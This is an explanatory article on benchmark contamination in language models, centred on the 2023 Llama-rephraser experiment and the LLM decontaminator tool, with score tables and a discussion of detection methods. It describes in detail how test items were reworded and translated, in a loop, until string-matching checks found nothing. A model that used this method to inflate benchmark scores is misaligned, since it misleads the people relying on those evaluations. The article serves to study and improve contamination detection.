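# Llama-rephraser: the 2023 LMSYS experiment on benchmark contamination

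## What is benchmark contamination, and how did developers check for it in 2023?

Llama-rephraser is a group of language models that five researchers announced on 14 November 2023 on the blog of LMSYS, the research group behind the chatbot-rating site Chatbot Arena. The models had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even then. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion. In *Catch me if you can!*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues reported that their models performed as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on three well-known tests. They said they had followed OpenAI's method of searching for leaked test data and "found no evidence of data contamination."

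Both statements were true. The researchers went on to explain in the post that they had trained the models on the test questions after rewording them or translating them into other languages. OpenAI's method looks for identical strings of characters, which the rewording had removed.

Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng, Joseph E. Gonzalez and Ion Stoica wrote *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). All five were at UC Berkeley, and Yang was also at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They posted the paper as a preprint on 8 November and revised it on 11 November. The LMSYS Org blog index dates the announcement 14 November. The preprint's public record lists no journal or conference version.

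### The three tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to score and compare AI models. The three benchmarks in the announcement cover general knowledge, programming and arithmetic reasoning.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Developers train language models on text gathered in bulk from the web, so they could have collected MMLU's questions even before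 the benchmark existed.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem gives a model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts only if the code passes all the automatic tests for that problem, 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

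GSM-8K is a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) compiled it because language models at the time had difficulty with reasoning in several steps, even when each step was easy.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's scores as 86.4% on MMLU, 67.0% on HumanEval and 92.0% on GSM-8K. Llama-rephraser, a 13-billion-parameter model, had to reach these scores to match GPT-4.

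### Why a leaked question inflates a score

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close equivalents. A score on 164 Python exercises, for example, is meant to estimate how well a model would do on similar exercises that weren't in its training data. A model that has trained on a question and its answer can produce the answer from memory, so getting it right is no longer evidence of how the model would handle a new problem.

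The size of the distortion depends on how much has leaked. Suppose a share $c$ of the questions is in the training data, and the model gets a share $a$ of the clean questions right and a share $b$ of the leaked ones. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-c)\,a + c\,b = a + c\,(b-a).$$

Leakage raises the total score by $c(b-a)$, where $a$ is the score the model would get without it. If a tenth of the test has leaked and the model scores 20 points higher on that tenth, the total rises by 2 points, which is easy to overlook. If the whole test has leaked, as in the Llama-rephraser experiment, the total rises by the full $b-a$.

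The size of $b$ depends on what leaked. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models generally did worse on test items that were online without their answers than on items that were online with them. They sometimes did worse on the question-only items than on clean ones. Prior exposure to a question is therefore weak evidence of an unfair advantage, and a search that looks only at questions can't separate harmless cases from harmful ones.

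### Matching strings of text

In 2023 most developers checked for contamination by n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the check flags a training text if it shares such a run with a test item. Take an invented test sentence in the manner of GSM-8K:

*A baker fills nine trays with twelve rolls each and sells half before noon.*

The test sentence has 14 words, so it contains ten 5-grams, from "A baker fills nine trays" to "and sells half before noon", but only two 13-grams. A web page that repeats the sentence word for word shares all of them. If the page has "a dozen" where the test has "twelve", it still shares the five 5-grams that don't include "twelve". It shares neither 13-gram, because both include that word.

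Searching for a short run of matching words would have caught this copy, but it would also have flagged many texts that weren't copies, because people often write the same five words in a row. Developers generally preferred long runs, which rarely match by accident, although changing a single word can prevent a match.

The best-known rule comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They put all words in lower case, removed the punctuation and searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark. They deleted each match and a 200-character window around it. They ignored runs that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most of those were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.

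A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books, and training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues applied the same idea after training. They marked a test item as "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document, then compared the model's score on the clean items with its score on the whole test. They set the length of the run for each benchmark according to how short its items were, using between 8 and 13 words for ordinary tests. The search marked more than half the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but in most cases the two scores were nearly the same. Many of the matches were false alarms. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 94% of the items were marked dirty because GPT-3 had trained on the source passages, but none of the matching documents contained the questions or answers.

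For GPT-4, OpenAI changed the unit from words to characters. The procedure in its report runs as follows:

1. Strip all spaces and symbols from both the test items and the training data, leaving letters and numbers.
2. Pick three stretches of 50 characters at random from each test item, or take the whole item if it is shorter.
3. Count the item as contaminated if any of the three occurs in a training example.
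4. Throw out the contaminated items and score the model again on the rest.

Yang and colleagues said they had followed this method. It does no better than the 13-gram rule on the baker sentence. Without spaces, the sentence has 61 letters, so it has 12 possible 50-letter stretches, and all of them contain the word "twelve".

OpenAI acknowledged that its search had weaknesses. It could miss a match if the test and training text differed slightly, and it could produce false alarms because it used only the question, not the answer. OpenAI also ran the search only on the pre-training data, the huge body of text from which the model first learns. It did not check the much smaller dataset used afterwards to adjust GPT-4's behaviour with human feedback, because it considered any particular question unlikely to be there.

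These rules stayed in use for years. *TinyGSM* (2023), a paper on small mathematics models that came out a month after Llama-rephraser, treats the 13-word rule as standard practice. It applied the rule to 11 million machine-written questions and found 22 that matched the GSM-8K test set, but acknowledged in a footnote that n-gram matching does not guard against every kind of contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) still used 50-character matches to examine 24 benchmarks, though it checked a stretch starting at every word of an item, whereas OpenAI had checked three stretches chosen at random.

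### Comparing meanings

A reworded sentence keeps its meaning, so the obvious remedy is to compare meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If one pictures each list as an arrow, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

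The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when their vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. "Twelve rolls" and "a dozen rolls" should have a similarity close to 1.

Similarity is a matter of degree, so whoever runs the check must choose a score above which two questions count as too similar. If that threshold is too high, the check misses reworded copies, and if it is too low, it flags questions that merely share a topic. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited even one benchmark, because questions within some MMLU subjects resemble one another far more than in others. At 0.8, the check could identify reworded questions in abstract algebra but had trouble finding them in sociology. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 produced many false alarms in abstract algebra.

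*TinyGSM* raises a deeper objection for mathematics. The embeddings it examined clustered texts by topic and hardly at all by the structure of the problem. Two questions about bakers may need different calculations, while a question about bakers and one about bus drivers may need the same calculation. A similarity score that mostly reflects topic is a poor guide in both cases, and changing the threshold does not fix this.

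### Checks that use the model

Checking for contamination with string matching or embeddings requires access to the model's training data, which outsiders often cannot get. OpenAI published no details of how it built GPT-4's dataset, so nobody else could repeat its search for contamination. Yang and colleagues describe two further checks that use the model itself.

One check is decoding matching, in which the tester gives the model the first part of a test question and sees whether it supplies the rest word for word, as it might if it had trained on the question. The tester doesn't need access to the training data. But a model may correctly complete a predictable sentence it has never seen, and a model trained on a reworded version of the question may not reproduce the original wording. Yang and colleagues note that, for these reasons, researchers often don't accept the result as proof.

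The other check uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affects how the model handles a given test question. The tester ranks the training texts by that estimate, and a person reads the top-ranked ones and judges whether any is a leak. This could in principle find a reworded copy, but it requires too much computation for training sets of realistic size.

The table shows the requirements Yang and colleagues list for all four, where $M$ is the size of the training set and $N$ is the size of the test set.

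| Check | Needs the training data | Needs the model | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | yes | no | $MN$ |
| Embedding similarity | yes | no | $MN + M + N$ |
| Decoding matching | no | yes | $N$ |
| Influence functions | yes | yes | $M^2 + MN$ |

The $M^2$ in the last row is what rules influence functions out: a training set can run to billions of documents.

### What developers had already found

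Developers had found considerable contamination using string matching alone. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's pre-training data. Removing those problems lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.58%. OpenAI also estimated contamination of about 0.6% for MMLU and 1% for GSM-8K, based on samples of 1,000 items, but did not rescore either benchmark. It had deliberately included part of GSM-8K's training set, which is meant for practice, in GPT-4's training, and advised readers to treat the GSM-8K result as somewhere between a fresh test and one the model had specifically prepared for.

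Meta's figures for Llama 2, the model family Yang and colleagues used for most of their experiment, look worse. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) counted a token (a word or word fragment that a model processes) as contaminated if it was part of a long run of tokens found in both the test item and the training data, allowing up to four mismatches. They called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its tokens were contaminated. By that measure, 1,536 of 14,042 MMLU questions (10.9%) were dirty. The largest Llama 2 model scored 78.2% on them and 67.7% on the others.

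With those numbers, the formula above gives an excess of a little over 1 point on the overall score of 68.9%. This estimate assumes that the leak explains the entire gap, but the dirty questions may have been easier. The gap was much wider in the humanities part of MMLU, at 85.8% against 62.7%. Touvron and colleagues concluded that contamination had probably raised the results only there and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with a small knock-on effect on MMLU as a whole.

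The contamination figures for GPT-4 (0.6%) and Llama 2 (10.9%) can't be used to rank how careful the two companies were, because the models had different training data and the companies used different rules to detect contamination. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

In all these reports, removing contaminated items barely changes the score, which seems reassuring, but the comparison has a flaw that no choice of matching rule can fix. It compares the score on the whole test with the score on the items the search did not flag. If the training data contains a reworded copy of a question, string matching counts that question as clean. Memorization then raises the clean score along with the overall score, so the difference between them stays small no matter how much has leaked. If every question has been reworded, the search flags nothing, the "clean"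 part is the entire test, and the two scores are identical.

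## How did a 13B model reach GPT-4's scores?

Yang and colleagues made their training data by having a strong language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, reword each test item. They discarded any version that a contamination check flagged as too close to the original. They then took existing models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained them further on this small dataset, a process called fine-tuning.

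### Rewording until the check finds nothing

The procedure takes the test items one at a time:

1. The language model writes a new version of the item that keeps its meaning.
2. A detector compares the new version with the original. Any contamination check can serve as the detector, including n-gram overlap and embedding similarity.
3. If the detector reports a match, the language model writes another version, and the detector checks that one.
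4. If the detector is still reporting matches after a set number of retries, the procedure drops the item.

Retrying only helps if the language model writes something different each time, so Yang and colleagues set its temperature above zero, which makes its choice of words partly random.

This loop made the clean result in the announcement almost certain, because the researchers had already discarded every version that the detector could match. They could not know beforehand whether a model would still benefit from the altered items.

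The alterations depended on the benchmark. For ordinary text, the language model used synonyms and changed the word order. MMLU needed more care, because long numbers and technical names can produce a match on their own. The researchers switched between commas and spaces in long numbers and between abbreviations and full names, and they changed the capitalization.

MMLU's answer options caused a separate problem. Two unrelated algebra questions that each ask whether two statements are true can have the same four options: both true, both false, only the first true, only the second true. With their letters, these options make 12 consecutive words, so a check for ten-word overlaps would report a match. Yang and colleagues therefore prepared two versions of the MMLU data, one with both the questions and the options reworded and one with only the questions reworded.

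HumanEval items are programs, so rewording them meant rewriting code. The language model renamed variables, changed the type of loop, wrote new examples and, where it could, used a different algorithm. It could also insert dead code, which has no effect on the result but breaks up matching strings. The usual contamination checks don't use a compiler to remove it. Some of the rewritten programs may have shared little with the originals except the task.

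### Janet's ducks

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a GSM-8K question about a woman who sells duck eggs. Here are the two wordings, phrase by phrase:

| Original | Reworded |
|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day. |
| She eats three for breakfast every morning | She consumes three of them for her morning meal |
| and bakes muffins for her friends every day with four. | and uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily. |
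| She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily | The remaining eggs are sold at the daily farmers' market |
| for \$2 per fresh duck egg. | for \$2 per egg. |
| How much in dollars does she make every day | What is the daily amount in dollars that she earns |
| at the farmers' market? | at the farmers' market? |

Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, so she has nine left to sell at two dollars each:

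$$(16 - 3 - 4) \times 2 = 18.$$

The answer is 18 dollars in both wordings. The longest runs of words they share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each. Yang and colleagues' check needed a run of ten, so it found nothing, and even a five-word limit would have missed this copy. The GPT-4 check ignores spaces and needs a shared run of 50 characters, but the longest here is 20.

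Yet the reworded question is easy to recognize. It still has Janet, the ducks, the muffins and the market, and the four numbers come in the same order. A model that has learned to answer "18" to one wording has plenty of cues to give the same answer to the other.

### The scores

The table shows the percentage of items each model got right. The MMLU figures for reworded items come from the version that rewords both the questions and the answer options. Yang and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B models, and OpenAI published the scores for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

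| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 45.3 | 32.9 | 14.6 |
| 7B, trained on reworded items | 82.0 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| 13B, before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 36.0 | 28.7 |
| 13B, trained on reworded items | 85.9 | 81.1 | 95.3 |
| 7B and 13B, trained on the original items | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 67.0 | 92.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the 13B models scored well below GPT-3.5 on all three tests. Afterwards, they beat GPT-4 on HumanEval and GSM-8K and came within half a point of it on MMLU. On HumanEval, the 13B model went from solving 59 of the 164 problems to solving 133, and even the 7B model slightly outscored GPT-4.

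"GPT-4" here means the model OpenAI released in March 2023. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on the GLM family of language models, also lists scores for later versions. The GPT-4 Turbo version from November 2023, when Llama-rephraser was announced, scored slightly higher than the 13B models on HumanEval (83.7%) and GSM-8K (95.7%) and slightly lower on MMLU (84.7%).

On MMLU and GSM-8K, the prompts for GPT-4 and the original Llama models included five solved examples before each question, while the prompts for the fine-tuned models included none. Solved examples usually help, so this difference is unlikely to explain the gains. But the fine-tuned models may not have needed examples, because they had already been trained on thousands of items in the right format.

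Both model sizes scored 100% on every test after training on the original items, so they had enough capacity to store the answers. After training on reworded items, the 13B models scored lower than that by 14.1 points on MMLU, 18.9 on HumanEval and 4.7 on GSM-8K. This suggests that they sometimes failed to connect a test item with its reworded copy. The gap may also exist partly because some rewordings accidentally changed the meaning, and because any items the procedure dropped were never in the training data. The gap is smallest on GSM-8K, perhaps because most of its reworded questions kept their names and numbers, as the question about Janet did.

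### Translation

Yang and colleagues also translated the MMLU questions into Chinese and the HumanEval programs into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then tested the models on the original English questions and Python problems.

| Training data | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, only the question reworded in English | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| MMLU, question and options in Chinese | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| MMLU, only the question in Chinese | 91.1 | 93.7 |
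| HumanEval in C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| HumanEval in five programming languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

A 13B model trained on a Chinese translation of MMLU scored 80.9% on the English version, 26.1 points higher than before that training. String matching finds almost no overlap between the Chinese and English versions. Yang and colleagues remark that translation turns a test of knowledge into "a translation task", because the model only has to recognize an English question as one it saw in Chinese during training.

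Oddly, the 13B model did better when only the question was translated into Chinese (93.7%) than when only the question was reworded in English (89.9%). Both scores were probably high because the answer options kept their original wording, and a model can recognize familiar options even when the question has changed. Translating the options as well removed that cue and lowered the score by 12.8 points, while rewording them in English lowered it by 4. The scores with altered options, 85.9% in English and 80.9% in Chinese, are therefore better evidence about leaks that string matching can't detect, especially since unchanged options can trigger a match if they are long enough.

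The gains on HumanEval were smaller. After training on HumanEval solutions written in C, the 13B model solved 79 problems (48.2%), which was 20 more than before and about the level of GPT-3.5. A model that has memorized an MMLU answer only has to pick a letter, but on HumanEval it still had to convert the C solution to Python.

The score rose to 67.1%, level with GPT-4, when the model was trained on all five languages. Yang and colleagues say this is because seeing several languages helps a model grasp that the translated and original programs do the same thing. They may be right, but this model also saw five versions of each problem while the C-trained model saw one, and the published scores don't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. C is also the only language with a published score for training on a single translation. JavaScript is closer to Python and might have done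 better alone.

### Several models, no published weights

Llama-rephraser's MMLU and GSM-8K scores come from fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and its HumanEval scores come from fine-tuned versions of CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. Yang and colleagues report no single model that matched GPT-4 on all three tests.

The README of the project's code repository, LMSYS's *llm-decontaminator* (2023), points to a dataset and training code for reproducing Llama-rephraser. It mentions no model weights, the learned parameter values needed to run a model, so anyone who wants to try the models on new questions apparently has to train them again.

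### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that training on reworded test questions can greatly raise a model's score without string matching detecting the leak. It does not show how much such leaks have raised the score of any released model, because the leak here was far heavier than an accidental one would be.

Yang and colleagues trained the Llama 2 models on the reworded MMLU test for 16 epochs, or full passes. The test has 14,042 questions, so each model was trained on about 225,000 questions, counting repeats, and the dataset contained nothing else. In ordinary training data, a reworded question from a web page might appear once or a few times among billions of other documents. Yang and colleagues give the number of epochs only for MMLU, so the amount of repetition for the other two benchmarks is less clear.

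If only a tenth of MMLU had leaked in reworded form and the 13B model had learned that tenth equally well, its total score would have risen by about 3.1 points instead of 31.1. A model that saw each question only once would probably learn less and gain fewer points. The experiment did not measure how much of the benchmark had leaked to any released model or how well that model had learned it, and both are needed to estimate the effect on its score.

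The researchers also didn't test the model on held-out items, meaning questions they had not added to the training data as a copy or an equivalent. They could have trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions and tested it on both halves. Improvement on only the trained half would mean the model had memorized particular questions, while improvement on both would mean it had learned something more general, such as the test's format or a method for solving its typical problems.

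This matters most for GSM-8K, where the 13B model's score rose by 66.6 points. Some of that rise may come from training on school math problems, which could also help with new ones. Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM-8K's training problems would have been a fairer baseline than Llama 2 without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues say their models "overfit" the benchmarks, which normally means a model does well on the material it was trained on and worse on new material. That is very plausible here, but they did not test it.

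In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) identify the same two gaps in the 2023 study: it lacked held-out items and a realistic amount of contamination. They included both in their own experiments and still found inflated scores.

In the announcement, Yang and colleagues write that a 13B model is "smart enough to 'generalize' beyond such variations". They are right to put "generalize" in quotation marks, because the models may have learned little more than the answers to particular questions. Carrying those answers over from one wording to another, and even from Chinese to English, takes real skill with language. But a high MMLU score is supposed to show knowledge of subjects such as law or medicine, and a model can recognize a paraphrased law question without knowing any law.

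Changing a number in the question about Janet's ducks could show whether a model is solving the problem or recalling the answer. If the ducks lay 20 eggs a day and everything else stays the same, Janet sells 13 eggs and earns 26 dollars. A model that works the problem out will answer 26, while one that has only memorized the original answer will still say 18. Both models answer 18 to the original question, so they get the same mark on the benchmark.

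## How does the LLM decontaminator work, and what did it find?

Yang and colleagues released the LLM decontaminator with their experiment. The tool searches training data for rephrased samples, their term for test items reworded or translated without a change of meaning. A strong language model can usually recognize a rephrased sample when it has both texts side by side, but comparing every training item with every test item is difficult because there are so many pairs.

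### A shortlist, then a judge

CodeAlpaca, one of the training sets the researchers examined, has about 20,000 items. Pairing each of them with each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives 3.28 million pairs. For MMLU and a training set of 184,000 items, the count is about 2.6 billion. Running GPT-4 on that many pairs would cost far too much, so the tool works in two stages:

1. For each test item, a small embedding model scores how close every training item is to it in meaning. The tool keeps the $k$ training items with the highest scores.
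2. The tool puts the test item and each of those $k$ items into a fixed prompt and asks GPT-4 whether the two are the same question in different words. GPT-4 answers "True" or "False".

For a benchmark of $N$ items, this takes

$$\text{judge calls} = N \times k,$$

however large the training set is. With $k=1$, the setting for CodeAlpaca, GPT-4 judged 164 pairs. The first stage still compares each test item with every training item, but those comparisons are cheap. The embedding model processes each text once, and after that each comparison is a short calculation on two lists of numbers.

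The shortlist also removes the need to choose a similarity threshold, since no single value suits every MMLU subject. Suppose a reworded sociology question scores 0.7 against the original, and unrelated sociology questions score about 0.3. A threshold of 0.8 would miss the copy, but it still ranks first, so it reaches GPT-4. An unrelated algebra question that scores 0.7 may also reach GPT-4, which can reject it.

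A copy that doesn't make the shortlist never reaches the judge, though, and embeddings are unreliable for mathematics. In *MathNet* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning and search, even the strongest embedding models ranked an equivalent problem first for only about 5% of queries. The test was hard because the models had to search 117,088 problems, including machine-made variants. They found an equivalent problem for more than half of the queries when longer lists of results counted, which is a good reason to set $k$ above 1.

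A low $k$ also makes the tool less useful for cleaning a training set. With $k=1$ it finds at most one copy of each test item, which is enough to estimate how much of a benchmark has leaked. But if the training set holds five copies of a question, deleting the one match leaves four.

### The test on 200 pairs

To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues put together sets of 200 pairs of questions. In each set, 100 pairs matched a test item with its altered copy and 100 pairs were random. They did this for three MMLU subjects and for HumanEval, and gave each method an F1 score:

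$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision (the share of flagged pairs that really are copies) and $R$ is recall (the share of copies that the method flags). Random guessing scores 0.5, and a method that finds no copies scores 0.

The "English embeddings" in the table all come from the same model. The second embedding model was a multilingual one for MMLU and CodeLlama for HumanEval.

| Altered items | 10-gram overlap | English embeddings | Second embedding model | LLM decontaminator |
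|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0 | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, reworded | 0 | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| HumanEval, reworded in Python | 0 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.995 |
| HumanEval, in C | 0 | 0.774 | 0.438 | 0.974 |
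| HumanEval, in JavaScript | 0 | 0.788 | 0.503 | 0.980 |

The zeros for 10-gram overlap result from how the researchers made the copies. The embedding scores are erratic. The multilingual model scored 0.985 on US history questions in Chinese but only 0.111 on US history questions reworded in English.

At least one embedding model beat the LLM decontaminator in four of the six MMLU rows, so Yang, Chiang and colleagues overstated its results when their announcement described it as more robust "in all cases with the highest f1 scores". Its advantage is consistency. Its lowest score was 0.94, while each embedding model failed badly on at least one test, and a developer can't know beforehand which one.

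The decontaminator raised no false alarms on the MMLU pairs, so its precision there was 1 and only missed copies lowered its F1 score. Its score of 0.94 means it found about 89% of the copies.

That clean record is weak evidence that false alarms are rare in practice, because random pairs are easy to tell apart. Two sociology questions picked at random are usually about different things. In a real search, GPT-4 gets only the closest match to each test item, so the pairs that aren't copies are the ones most easily mistaken for copies. The test also didn't measure how often the first stage leaves a copy off the shortlist, because the researchers supplied the pairs themselves.

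Using equal numbers of copies and random pairs also inflates precision. For example, a judge that flags 95% of copies and 2% of random pairs would have a precision of about 98% if half the pairs were copies, but only about 32% if one pair in 100 were a copy.

### What the scan found

Yang and colleagues then ran the tool on public training sets. Each percentage below is the share of a benchmark's test items for which the tool found a match.

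| Training data | Items searched | Benchmark | Test items matched | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
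| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
| MATHInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.58% |
| FLAN (reasoning subset) | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

The Stack, StarCoder-Data and RedPajama are large pre-training datasets, and the scan covered only their code. MATH is a set of competition problems with separate training and test questions. Most of the other datasets contain instructions and answers for fine-tuning.

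CodeAlpaca's 12.8% is the share of benchmark problems with a match in the dataset. The 21 matches make up only about 0.1% of the dataset's items. For the three large collections, the complete dataset probably covers more of the benchmark than the sample does, because adding files can only add matches. The scan covered 4 gigabytes of The Stack's roughly 3 terabytes. The samples also may not have been random. Example code in the tool's README, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, takes the first 500,000 Python files of StarCoder-Data.

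The MMLU figures are the weakest. The tool raised no false alarms in 300 random pairs across the three subjects, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 140 MMLU questions, more than the 75 or 76 it reported. The same rate could account for only one or two of the HumanEval matches.

### How model-written data can leak a test

CodeAlpaca is the most worrying case because apparently nobody copied anything into it on purpose. OpenAI's Davinci-003 wrote it using self-instruct, in which a language model gets a few example tasks, writes new ones in the same style and answers them.

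Test items can get into such a dataset in two ways. The model generating the data may have trained on HumanEval, which had been public since 2021, and reproduce a problem in altered form. Or it may write a short Python exercise that happens to match one of the 164 problems, since simple exercises are common. The wording usually changes either way, so string matching finds nothing. Developers had already used CodeAlpaca to train other models, including Tulu, so a leak in one dataset can spread to models whose makers never saw the test. Yang and colleagues point out that Microsoft's report on its Phi-1 model also described model-written exercises that closely resembled HumanEval problems without sharing long strings with them.

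### What the matches look like

Some of the examples Yang and colleagues published are not reworded at all. One HumanEval problem defines a string as "happy" if it has at least three letters and every three in a row are different. The Stack contains a file with the same function name, definition, examples and solution, plus two labels that mark the prompt and the solution. The published matches from MATHInstruct are MATH test questions with a request for a Python program added at the end. One, about the volume of a cone, shares more than 40 consecutive words with the test question. Ordinary string matching would have caught all of these. The scan did not include a string-matching count for the same datasets, so it's unclear how many of the 769 MATHInstruct matches could be found only with GPT-4.

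StarCoder-Data still contained an altered HumanEval problem, even though its makers had removed files containing the benchmark's descriptions or solutions. The problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is a cube. The matching file must be a copy, because it repeats the original description's misspelling of "integer" as "ingeger". Someone had turned the problem into an exercise in finding a bug and added a remark in the middle of the description. The remark may be why the earlier filter missed the file.

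The MATH training set contains a genuine rewording of a test question. The test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81, and the longest run of words they share is "How many".

Other matches are textbook exercises that anyone might write. CodeAlpaca has a function that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ with a loop, while HumanEval's solution uses Python's built-in sum. Evol-Instruct-Code has the standard function for Fibonacci numbers. The match from RedPajama converts a number to another base, but it uses a different method from HumanEval's solution and handles more bases. Nothing in these files suggests that whoever wrote them had seen HumanEval.

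Leaked questions are even harder to separate from ordinary knowledge on MMLU. One test question asks which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich, and FLAN contains a passage about the sandwich followed by nearly the same question. Another asks what "nuclear family" means, and WizardLM-Evol-Instruct contains a request to define the term. A model would learn both answers from an encyclopedia, and MMLU is supposed to measure this kind of knowledge.

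### Where contamination begins

Yang and colleagues argue that rephrased samples count as contamination because training on them distorts the score. By that standard, a Fibonacci function in the training data counts no matter who wrote it, since training on it makes the test problem easier. The objection is that such exercises are part of ordinary programming. Removing every version from a large training set would be nearly impossible, and the resulting model would lack something most programmers know. For these items it makes more sense to blame the benchmark, because a problem that appears in every introductory course can't measure how a model handles new problems, whatever the developer removes.

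Yang and colleagues found that a training question and a test question in GSM-8K can differ only in their numbers. As with the altered question about Janet's ducks, a memorized answer would be wrong, but a model can reuse the memorized steps. A correct answer may therefore be weak evidence that the model could have worked out those steps itself. Yang and colleagues asked the research community to debate whether such pairs count as contamination.

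The answer can change the results considerably. *LLM-based data decontamination*, NVIDIA's documentation for a tool built on the LMSYS method, includes a sample run that searches the MATH training set for matches to 5,070 test questions, made up of the 5,000 MATH test questions and 70 from two competitions. With a Llama model as judge, the run flagged 705 questions, or 13.91%. Even if those included all 70 competition questions, the other 635 came from MATH, about eight times the 79 that Yang and colleagues found.

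NVIDIA's run used $k=1$, the smallest possible value, so a longer shortlist can't explain the difference. It must come mainly from the embedding model, the judge or the judge's instructions. A broader definition of "the same question" would explain it well, because the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) notes that a significant share of MATH's training problems closely resemble test problems in concept or structure. A contamination rate from an LLM judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge's instructions.

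Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates more broadly than the 2023 paper does. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if it contains the solution to a test problem, even when its wording doesn't identify it as the same problem. A training problem more general than the test problem can qualify.

### From measuring leaks to removing them

In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to clean a dataset. They had used a Llama model to write 569,000 new math questions modeled on the training questions of MATH and GSM-8K, so accidental copies of test questions were likely. They reversed the search by retrieving the five most similar test questions for each new question. This checks every new question, even if many of them copy the same test question.

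They gave their judge each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can affect a language model's answer. That took ten calls per question, about 5.7 million in all. A single "yes" was enough to remove a question, and they removed about 50,000, nearly 9%. A rule this strict probably removes some uncontaminated questions, but a developer who can generate more loses little.

Decontamination could only cover benchmarks that existed at the time. Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, came out after training had finished, and a later check found about 1.4% of its questions in the training data.

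Other dataset builders later used similar methods. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) and *MegaScience* (2025), which present training sets for mathematics and science, also describe retrieving the five nearest test items and having a smaller Llama model judge them. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes checking for exact matches and shared 8-grams, then searching with embeddings.

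### Two approaches in 2026

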